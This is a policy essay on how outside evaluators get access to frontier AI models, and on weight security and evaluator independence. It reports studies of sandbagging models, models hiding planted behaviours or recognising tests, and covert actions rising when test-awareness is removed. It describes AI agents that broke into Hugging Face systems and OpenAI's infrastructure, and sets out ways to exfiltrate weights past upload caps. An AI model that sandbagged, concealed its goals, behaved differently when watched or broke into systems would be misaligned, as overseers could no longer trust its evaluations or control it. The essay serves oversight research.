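For estimates of the fairness gap, looking inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an evaluator can improve the estimate by collecting more outputs, which any host can supply.

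Goyal and colleagues score the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one lie and one honest reply at random, and let s be the score the probe gives each of them. Then

AUROC = P(s(lie) > s(honest)) + ½ P(s(lie) = s(honest))

A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every lie above every honest reply has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of the probe's verdicts are right. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC catches about 72% of lies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest replies. If only one reply in 1,000 is a lie, that threshold produces about 14 false alarms for every lie caught.

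In the manipulation task, the evaluator submits one input and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Less careful cheating took less access to detect. When the simulated developer didn't match the confidence, the logit was enough for near-perfect detection.

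This result matters for developer hosting because the company that might cheat also supplies the activations. In the simulation, the developer passed on genuine activations for the wrong input. A more determined one could try to fake those as well, which Goyal and colleagues think would be harder than changing a single output but did not test. (The next section but one covers hosts that swap in a different model.)

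### One layer is nearly enough for familiar lies

The lie-detection task comes closest to the truth probe in earlier sections. It uses transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset, in which a user asks a model whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe gets the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs for the four models with the largest probe:

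| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Log-probabilities added | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer added | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more layers added | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer scores higher on 100 transcripts (0.92) than a probe without that access scores on 3,000 (0.90). Each further layer adds 0.01 or less on average. At 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035.

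The comparison between 0.92 and 0.90 varies a lot by model. The small set with one layer scores higher on Qwen (0.98 to 0.88) and Llama (0.94 to 0.92), the two sets are level on Gemma at 0.93, and the larger set without any hidden layer scores higher on Mistral (0.88 to 0.85). An access rule based on one model, such as letting a developer with a narrow interface offer one layer and refuse the rest, could therefore be wrong for another. Goyal and colleagues always added the layer nearest the output first, so their results do not show whether it is the best single layer to offer.

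A bigger problem is that the probes learned mostly about one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tried them, without retraining, on three others:

- a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question
- it deliberately picks the wrong option on such a question
- it claims to have the opposite of its usual character, for example that it is selfish

With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option lies, Llama's probe scored 0.57 with log-probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. On average, more training transcripts also made the probes slightly worse at new kinds of lies whenever they used hidden layers.

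The likely reason is that the activations come from a run that included the instruction to deceive, so a probe can score well by detecting traces of the instruction. Goyal and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation. An evaluator checking a real model has no such instruction to detect. The finding that one layer is nearly enough therefore applies to tests where she already has labelled examples of the behaviour, and is little guide to how much access she needs when she doesn't know what she is looking for.

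### Looking for an unknown fault

Researchers study that harder problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

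This game, which supporters of deeper access often cite, involved only four teams, and the winners had advantages besides access to internals. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that helped in earlier experiments with the game did so by leading the auditor to the training data that had caused the odd behaviour. An outside evaluator with activations but no training data might have done much worse.

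Anthropic has since tested that case on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors without the training data found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that turns activations into text. This is better evidence that reading activations helps, though the auditors still usually failed and Anthropic calls the test a toy model.

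The new tool also shows why a list of permitted signals can be misleading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to build one. It needs activations from only one middle-to-late layer. One copy of the model, the verbalizer V, learns to describe an activation h in words, and a second copy, the reconstructor R, learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training makes the rebuilding error as small as possible:

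L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that captures more of the activation allows a better reconstruction. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their descriptions also include made-up details, so researchers look for recurring themes and check the findings by other methods.

An evaluator needs access to one layer of the target model to use such a tool, but she has to train two copies of the model to build it, and no menu for reading activations would allow that. A developer that has the finished tool could give it to her, which is roughly what access parity would require, but she would then depend on a tool that the developer had trained.

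### Evidence from two larger tests

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those two (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the activations. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that their answers did not reveal the sandbagging. The probes did better than the transcripts, but the other team had added distracting habits, such as double negatives, that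 triggered the probes.

In the second phase, the investigators could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly. Training on one worked example from the test always restored a sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. It may also work less well on a model that sandbags strategically than on one locked with a password.

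Fine-tuning, a form of grey-box access, was the most useful technique in the game described in the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. The paper reports that outside testers do not always get fine-tuning access.

The main evidence that evaluators can do without internals comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model.

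The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. A helper model wrote many openings of ordinary text, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that used activations raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and sent the agent after false leads.

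AuditBench is a good reason not to assume that deeper access gives better results, but its scores partly reflect the agent's skill. In one case, a tool identified features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one or a human expert might have followed the clue. The success of text completion may not carry over to other models either, because it worked best on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, the kind of text the tool is designed to elicit. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

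### When a model recognises the test

Planted behaviours cannot show how often a real model's text leaves out something important. Anthropic tried to measure one such omission in Claude Mythos Preview by counting how often the model recognised that it was in a test. The researchers used their activation-reading tool just before each reply in simulated conversations. They found no sign of recognition in 83.0% of turns, unclear signs in 9.4%, and recognition in some form in the remaining 7.6%. Apollo Research gives the split as 6.5% of turns with unverbalized recognition and 0.8% with verbalized recognition.

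On these figures, an evaluator who reads only text would miss most of the cases. The tool can be wrong, and a separate probe for test recognition agreed with it only weakly. But in real use, the tool found recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside the company.

It is less clear how much the hidden recognition affected the model's behaviour. Mythos Preview did not score noticeably differently in the scenarios where recognition was most common. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations in an earlier version of the model, misbehaviour increased, but the increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the activations suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

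Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found a larger effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. For this kind of experiment, evaluators need a host that lets them rewrite a model's reasoning partway through, but they don't need to see activations. The method works only while models write such thoughts down. If models increasingly recognize tests without writing that they have, as the Mythos Preview figures suggest they can, evaluators will need to read and steer activations to run the same kind of experiment.

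### What a host has to provide

The tests differ in what they require from whoever runs the model:

| Function | Tests that use it | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the raw prompt | The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests; editing a model's reasoning | Accept input that a customer interface may block |
| Log-probabilities | Measuring rare answers; small gains in detecting lies | Return a few numbers per token |
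| One layer's activations | Probes for lies; reading signs of test recognition with a finished tool | Copy out the activations, or run the probe and return its scores |
| Steering | Suppressing test recognition | Let the evaluator change a running computation |
| Gradients | Guiding the search for jailbreaks | Run the calculation backwards, which serving software does not normally do |
| Fine-tuning | Recovering abilities that a model hides | Run training and keep a separate set of changes for each evaluator |
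| Full weights, or her own code beside them | Building an activation reader; trying a method nobody has listed | Hand over a copy, or run a sandbox and check what leaves it |

A developer could offer everything except free use of the weights as a fixed set of options. None of the experiments above measured what gradients add, so the case for including them still rests on the argument that they make attacks more efficient. Control of the raw prompt deserves more attention in debates about white-box access, because it produced the largest improvement in AuditBench and exposes nothing about the model's internals.

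De facto white-box access lets an evaluator do all of this on someone else's machine, so the evidence on how deep her access must be mainly concerns how much freedom the host must give her. Whether she can trust a developer to give her that freedom is a separate question.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody has directly compared a fixed menu with free use of the weights on the same models. AuditBench would be a good starting point, since its models are public. Researchers could assign investigators at random to four groups:

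- one controls the raw prompt and reads the text
- one also has a menu with log-probabilities, activations from any single layer and a few approved forms of steering
- one has the same menu plus fine-tuning
- one can run any code on the weights

Every group should get the same amount of time and computing power, and none should see the training data, since that made the result of the 2025 game hard to interpret. The investigators should include human experts and stronger agents than Haiku 4.5. Some of the models should have nothing wrong with them, because otherwise a group that accuses every model, as the UK institute's investigators nearly did, would seem to do well. The organisers should also record every request for something that isn't offered.

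AuditBench's 14 behaviours are too few to detect a modest difference, and all of them are artificial. Developers could add models that developed faults by accident. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activations to form a theory about the cause, which led them to faulty training data. The developer already knows the cause in such cases, so it can judge whether outsiders have found it.

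If the investigators with a menu and fine-tuning found nearly as many faults as those with free use of the weights, a good interface on the developer's servers would be enough for most evaluations. A large gap would count against any host that insists on approving each operation in advance. It would also favour an institute or a neutral facility if developers would not allow outside code on their machines. If investigators who controlled only the raw prompt found as many faults as the others, evaluators could stop negotiating for access to activations and ask instead for more time, better agents and models without safeguards.

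## Which arrangement best protects the weights

A developer can lose control of a model if a thief copies the stored weights, or if someone with permission to use the model learns enough from the interface's outputs to imitate it or work out its design. Each additional site that stores the weights makes theft more likely. Leakage through the interface starts as soon as outsiders can use the model, even if the developer is the only host.

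### What one more copy adds

Let p be the chance that a thief takes the developer's copy within a year, and q the chance that a thief takes one from an outside host. If the two events are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

If, to use invented figures, the risk of theft were 5% at the developer and 1% at a very well-guarded institute, and the two risks were independent, giving the institute a copy would raise the total risk from 5% to 5.95%. The risk rises even though the institute is five times as safe, because the developer still has its own copy and a thief can choose between them.

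An outside host can make up for this only if its interface leaks less than the developer's. If r is the chance of a serious leak through the developer's interface and s is the chance of one through the outside host's, moving the evaluators to the outside host improves security roughly when q + s < r.

The added risk also depends on how many copies already exist. A popular model runs in many data centres. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. If all locations are equally secure, adding one to a model's existing 20 raises the risk of theft by about 5%, while adding one to an unreleased model's existing two raises it by about half. The argument against extra copies is therefore much stronger for unreleased models.

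### How well developers guard their own copy

The usual scale for p comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers a system can hold off. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says it covers 38 distinct kinds of attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels roughly as follows:

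| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations (at this level, only a plausible claim) |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below level 3. The rating comes from two unnamed people, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what developers promise in public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is about level 3, and others have made no public commitment.

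That report also found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, although a government that had copied a model would keep quiet about it, and the developer might never notice. The developers evidently take the threat seriously, since OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure during a test in July 2026, and that the company is tightening access to its weights.

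It is reasonable to guess that the developer would best protect the weights from criminals, but doubtful that it would best protect them from foreign governments. Nobody has published a rating of CAISI, the UK institute or NDIF on the same scale, so it is hard to say who would do better.

A government institute with cleared staff would likely have an advantage over a private company in vetting the people who can reach the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what security level 5 would require, plans for attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Cleared staff would not be enough to reach it, however, because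 Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips also fall short.

Their draft would change how evaluators work at any host. The weights would stay in guarded zones, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. (They call these zones "Weight Enclaves", meaning whole systems rather than the secure enclaves inside a processor.) Researchers would do interpretability work inside the zones, using only code that staff had tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, and larger transfers would use encrypted disks.

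At level 5, an evaluator would have to work at a protected site instead of logging in over the internet, and she could not rewrite a probe and run it the same day. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so an interface that companies build now may have to move behind these barriers within a few years.

### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

RAND's levels describe attackers of every kind. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, looked specifically at the risks of letting evaluators in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort them into seven categories:

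- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
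- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake reveals sensitive material.
- **Credential compromise:** a thief uses an evaluator's stolen login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes little. These are the ratings for querying a model and for reading and writing its internals:

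| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Writing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |
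| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that "writing" carries the most risk overall, but their categories are broad. "Reading" covers both activations and the weights themselves, and its high rating for theft comes largely from the possibility of copying the weights directly. An evaluator who receives one layer's activations through a filter has no access to the weights. "Writing" covers both steering, whose effect ends with the request, and permanent changes to the weights. The ratings are probably too high for the narrow interfaces described in earlier sections.

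In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved external researchers without restricting access to the files, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the clearest public case of a developer losing control of a model's weights by sharing them. A single institute that kept the weights on guarded machines would be a far safer recipient than a large group of researchers who could download them, but the leak shows why a developer would want more than a signed agreement before handing over a copy.

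Insiders at the developer are also a risk. As an example of capability reconstruction, Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing details of the hardware and software the company uses to train AI.

The taskforce's controls combine technical measures with procedures and contracts. To prevent theft, it suggests secure enclaves, environments from which nobody can export data, session logs, personnel screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To guard against stolen logins, it suggests hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. It also suggests credentials that expire automatically and checks for dormant accounts. The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although the matrix rates that risk high for write access. A simple remedy would be to let evaluators modify only a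 separate copy that never serves customers.

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts and three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants came from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. The researchers call the ratings "merely indicative". Google, which has an interest in how people judge the risks of access to its models, funded the project, although the paper argues for making access workable rather than restricting it.

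The matrix cannot show who should host, because it rates types of access rather than hosts and leaves out access by government regulators. The paper also assigns every technical control to the developer, which suits an evaluation on the developer's own machines. If an institute or a university ran the model, someone would have to reassign those duties.

### How much data has to leave

Limits on outgoing data do more than any other control to let outsiders study a model without letting them copy its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

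The following illustration uses round numbers and describes no real model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Let it have 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token, also at two bytes. All the layer outputs for one token then come to

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes

and about 610,000 tokens' worth of them takes up as much space as the weights. That doesn't mean the activations contain the weights. It means that a host who lets an evaluator download every layer has to allow so much traffic that a copy of the model could hide in it.

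Now give the evaluator 3,000 transcripts, the most that Goyal and colleagues used for each model in their lie-detection test, and assume 500 tokens in each. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day:

| What leaves | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, every token | 4.9 terabytes | About 490 days |
| The weights | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| One layer, every token | 49 gigabytes | 5 days |
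| One layer, averaged over each transcript on the server | 98 megabytes | 1% of a day's allowance |

Averaging cuts the download by a factor of 500 and lets the host set a much lower download cap. The evaluator loses some detail, since a signal that appears at a single word may vanish in an average over 500 words. She could avoid that loss by training the probe on the server, if the host permits it.

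The 200 days are an upper limit, because a thief could compress the weights first. Making the file four times smaller would cut the time to 50 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how far compression can shrink a stolen model, and still calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The cap also has to apply to all users combined, as Bau proposed for NDIF. Otherwise, ten evaluators with 10 gigabytes a day each could move the uncompressed weights in 20 days if they colluded, or if one thief had all their logins.

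Even 50 days is useful if somebody is watching the traffic, but a cap that nobody monitors only makes the thief wait.

A machine used only for evaluations can have a far tighter cap on outgoing data than one that serves customers. If a service sends out a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, that is 4 terabytes of text, or twice the size of the example model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text to allow a tighter cap, but a busy service will still need a high one. An institute or a neutral facility would have an advantage here because it would have no customers, though a developer can get the same advantage by running evaluations on a separate machine.

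Fixed menus of operations also need a cap on total outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each authorised. A host that checks each operation separately could miss such an attack, but the cap would still limit how much data gets out.

### What a cap cannot stop

The number of layers in a model or a good idea about how to train one can fit in a text message, so no practical limit on outgoing data will prevent either from leaking.

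RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the earlier framework to techniques and design know-how, with 44 kinds of attack and five new security levels. RAND notes that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company can guard its weights in one place, but its insights, RAND points out, are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

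For leaks of know-how, the usual order of the hosts partly reverses, because evaluators who work at the developer can overhear its plans. Staff at an institute that holds a copy of the model will learn its architecture and some of the serving software, but they needn't learn how the developer trained it. A remote user of a narrow interface learns least. Embedding evaluators at the developer avoids an extra copy of the weights but exposes more of the company's know-how, so a developer has to decide whether it is more afraid of losing the weights or the know-how.

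A cap also does little to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. A million replies of 500 tokens, at four bytes per token, come to 2 gigabytes, a fifth of one day's allowance in the example.

Outsiders already extract capabilities from models on developers' own servers, without access to internals. The NSA, FBI and CISA said that six AI firms based in China had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI handled its models' reasoning that could have made imitating the models cheaper.

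A few dozen vetted evaluators sending ordinary prompts add little to the existing risk that someone will train an imitation on a model's outputs. They might add more if they receive activations, logits or unedited reasoning, which give an imitator more information per reply than the text that customers get. To reduce this risk, a host can limit the number of queries, forbid training on the results by contract, and review usage patterns to some extent. The RUSI taskforce recommends such a review. But a host that studies an evaluator's queries also learns what she is testing for, which is the subject of a later section.

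### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Extra copies of the weights | Main risk of theft | Main risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting | None at a new site | Existing intruders and insiders, plus stolen evaluator logins | Know-how, if evaluators work on site |
| Government hosting | One for each government | Spies, insiders, or misuse by the government itself | Architecture, to the institute's staff |
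| Neutral hosting | One for each facility | Intruders, if a university's security is below the developer's | Many remote users on one interface |
| Secure hardware | None at the developer's site, one encrypted copy elsewhere | Whoever can physically tamper with the machine | The same as for any interface, without egress control |

The developer has the best case for hosting an unreleased model. It can put a copy on an isolated machine in a building it already guards, cap the output, and require evaluators to use company laptops. This makes r small, so an outside host would find q + s < r very hard to satisfy. The case depends on the developer setting up that machine. If it instead opens a new route into the network where it keeps its other models, a stolen evaluator login could do more damage there than at an institute with a single copy.

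The choice of host makes less difference to the risk of theft when a model already runs in dozens of data centres. One more copy on a classified government network with no internet connection might add very little risk. OpenAI evidently found the risk acceptable when it agreed to install a model at Los Alamos. The developer's fear of the government itself remains, and security levels do not measure it.

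A university facility is the hardest to defend at present because it would start with less security than the developer and attract the same spies. It could still reasonably hold withdrawn models, or newer ones similar in ability to existing open-weight models.

Secure hardware would lower q at an outside host, but not to zero, because whoever owns the machine can tamper with it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers ordinary enclaves insufficient for highly sensitive national-security settings.

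### Evidence that would settle the matter

Most of this comparison depends on guesses about p, q, r and s. Independent reviewers could replace some of these guesses by rating a developer's evaluation machine, an institute's data centre and a neutral facility on RAND's scale. They would have to keep the details secret but could publish the levels. If the institute were rated level 4 and the developer level 3, the objection to a government copy of a widely deployed model would be much weaker.

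A staged theft would be a better test. Each host could store a decoy file as large as a frontier model's weights, so that no real weights would be at risk. The same team of professional attackers could try to steal the decoy from each host, with the same budget and the same few months. The reviewers would record how often the team succeeded and how long the host took to notice. The attackers should also get a working evaluator login at each site, because outside access adds that route of attack.

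Measuring leakage requires a different experiment, which researchers could run on open-weight models. One team would try to imitate a model using only the text that customers see. A second team, with the same budget and number of queries, would also get the activations and logits that the proposed interface provides. If both imitations were equally good, developers would have little reason to refuse internals access for fear of distillation. If the second were much better, every host would have to return less data per query, and evaluators would have to do more work on the server.

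## Whether the evaluator is independent and the model is the real one

An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still produce a misleading report. Whoever controls access can pick an evaluator who is unlikely to criticize, forbid awkward questions, end the work early or remove findings from the report. A host can also give the evaluator a model that nobody else uses. These powers are separate, so a developer can give up one and keep the rest.

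### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. The Redwood researcher worked under contract to METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

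The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The inquiry could therefore explain much of what happened at Hugging Face, but it could not determine whether OpenAI was running its agents safely.

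The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Requiring the company to give investigators the same access as its staff would not have helped, because a company can meet that requirement by denying access to everyone.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their authors, they found that the transcripts were probably missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held only about 30% of it. The company then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team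 already had. It selected them with a simple search and disclosed the search terms. The final set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit but extended the work to six days over three visits. The investigators say the extra data greatly strengthened their report, but they had no right to the extra time or data. After the first visit, they had offered to go ahead with the smaller set of data, as long as they could describe its gaps.

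OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement on this, but they at least know OpenAI made cuts.

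METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. According to Redwood Research, which published the same report, about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators did not catch the model lying about the transcripts, but they could not rule out that it had. Using a rival company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on a separate machine would have avoided both problems, though its analysis might have been worse.

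METR also admits that its relationship with OpenAI affected the report. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but the investigators did not see that document before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

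### A report that companies could leave

METR had negotiated different terms for a study earlier that year, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential details it could disclose.

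None of them had the right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, but only as a courtesy. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval.

However, any company could leave the study without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. To see how this could distort the results, let b be the share of companies about which an evaluator finds something damaging, and e the chance that such a company leaves. If companies with good results always stay, the share of damaging results among those that remain is

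b(1 − e) / (1 − be)

In a hypothetical case where 40% of companies had damaging results and half of those left the study, readers would see damaging results for 25% of the companies that remained. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's study, but the terms would have kept readers from finding out. METR could let readers see who left by announcing the participants at the start.

The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

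Donations fund METR, so it is better able than most evaluators to resist pressure from developers. But it also uses access and tokens from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, much of METR's work would become harder, though METR would not go bankrupt.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan,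 2026) adds that they wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies worry that evaluators who work on site could take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation. Employees may be less frank in front of a colleague, which is why the evaluators asked in their open letter for private conversations with staff. Evaluators who can work at only one company at a time will find it harder to compare companies.

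The two sides may also disagree in good faith about what counts as a secret. Another source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. For example, details of how a company trained a model to find software flaws could help a competitor, but they could also explain why the model breaks into systems nobody asked it to touch.

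Stan summarises the replies both companies gave Reuters. Anthropic said the account was not true of all its evaluators. Its established partners control their own methods and publications, it said, but a firm new to the work needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until the firm knows the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that an evaluator may disclose that the cuts were substantial.

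Reuters' sources are anonymous and the talks changed from week to week, but the companies' own replies confirm that each kept some control. A right to approve reports is stronger than a right to redact them, because an evaluator can still publish the rest of a redacted report and say that something is missing, but one who needs approval may be unable to publish at all. Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by new firms, which probably have the least bargaining power.

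Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that redactions will stay within those limits. She calls them "a political and commercial question, not a technical one" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The companies could address her concern by letting an arbitrator read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. This would reveal the secrets to one more person, but not to the public.

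### Who picks the auditor

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies that signed it hire their own outside auditors. According to Mascellino, the auditor checks whether a company's internal controls work and reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed. The auditor can therefore at least reach the board if managers dislike a finding.

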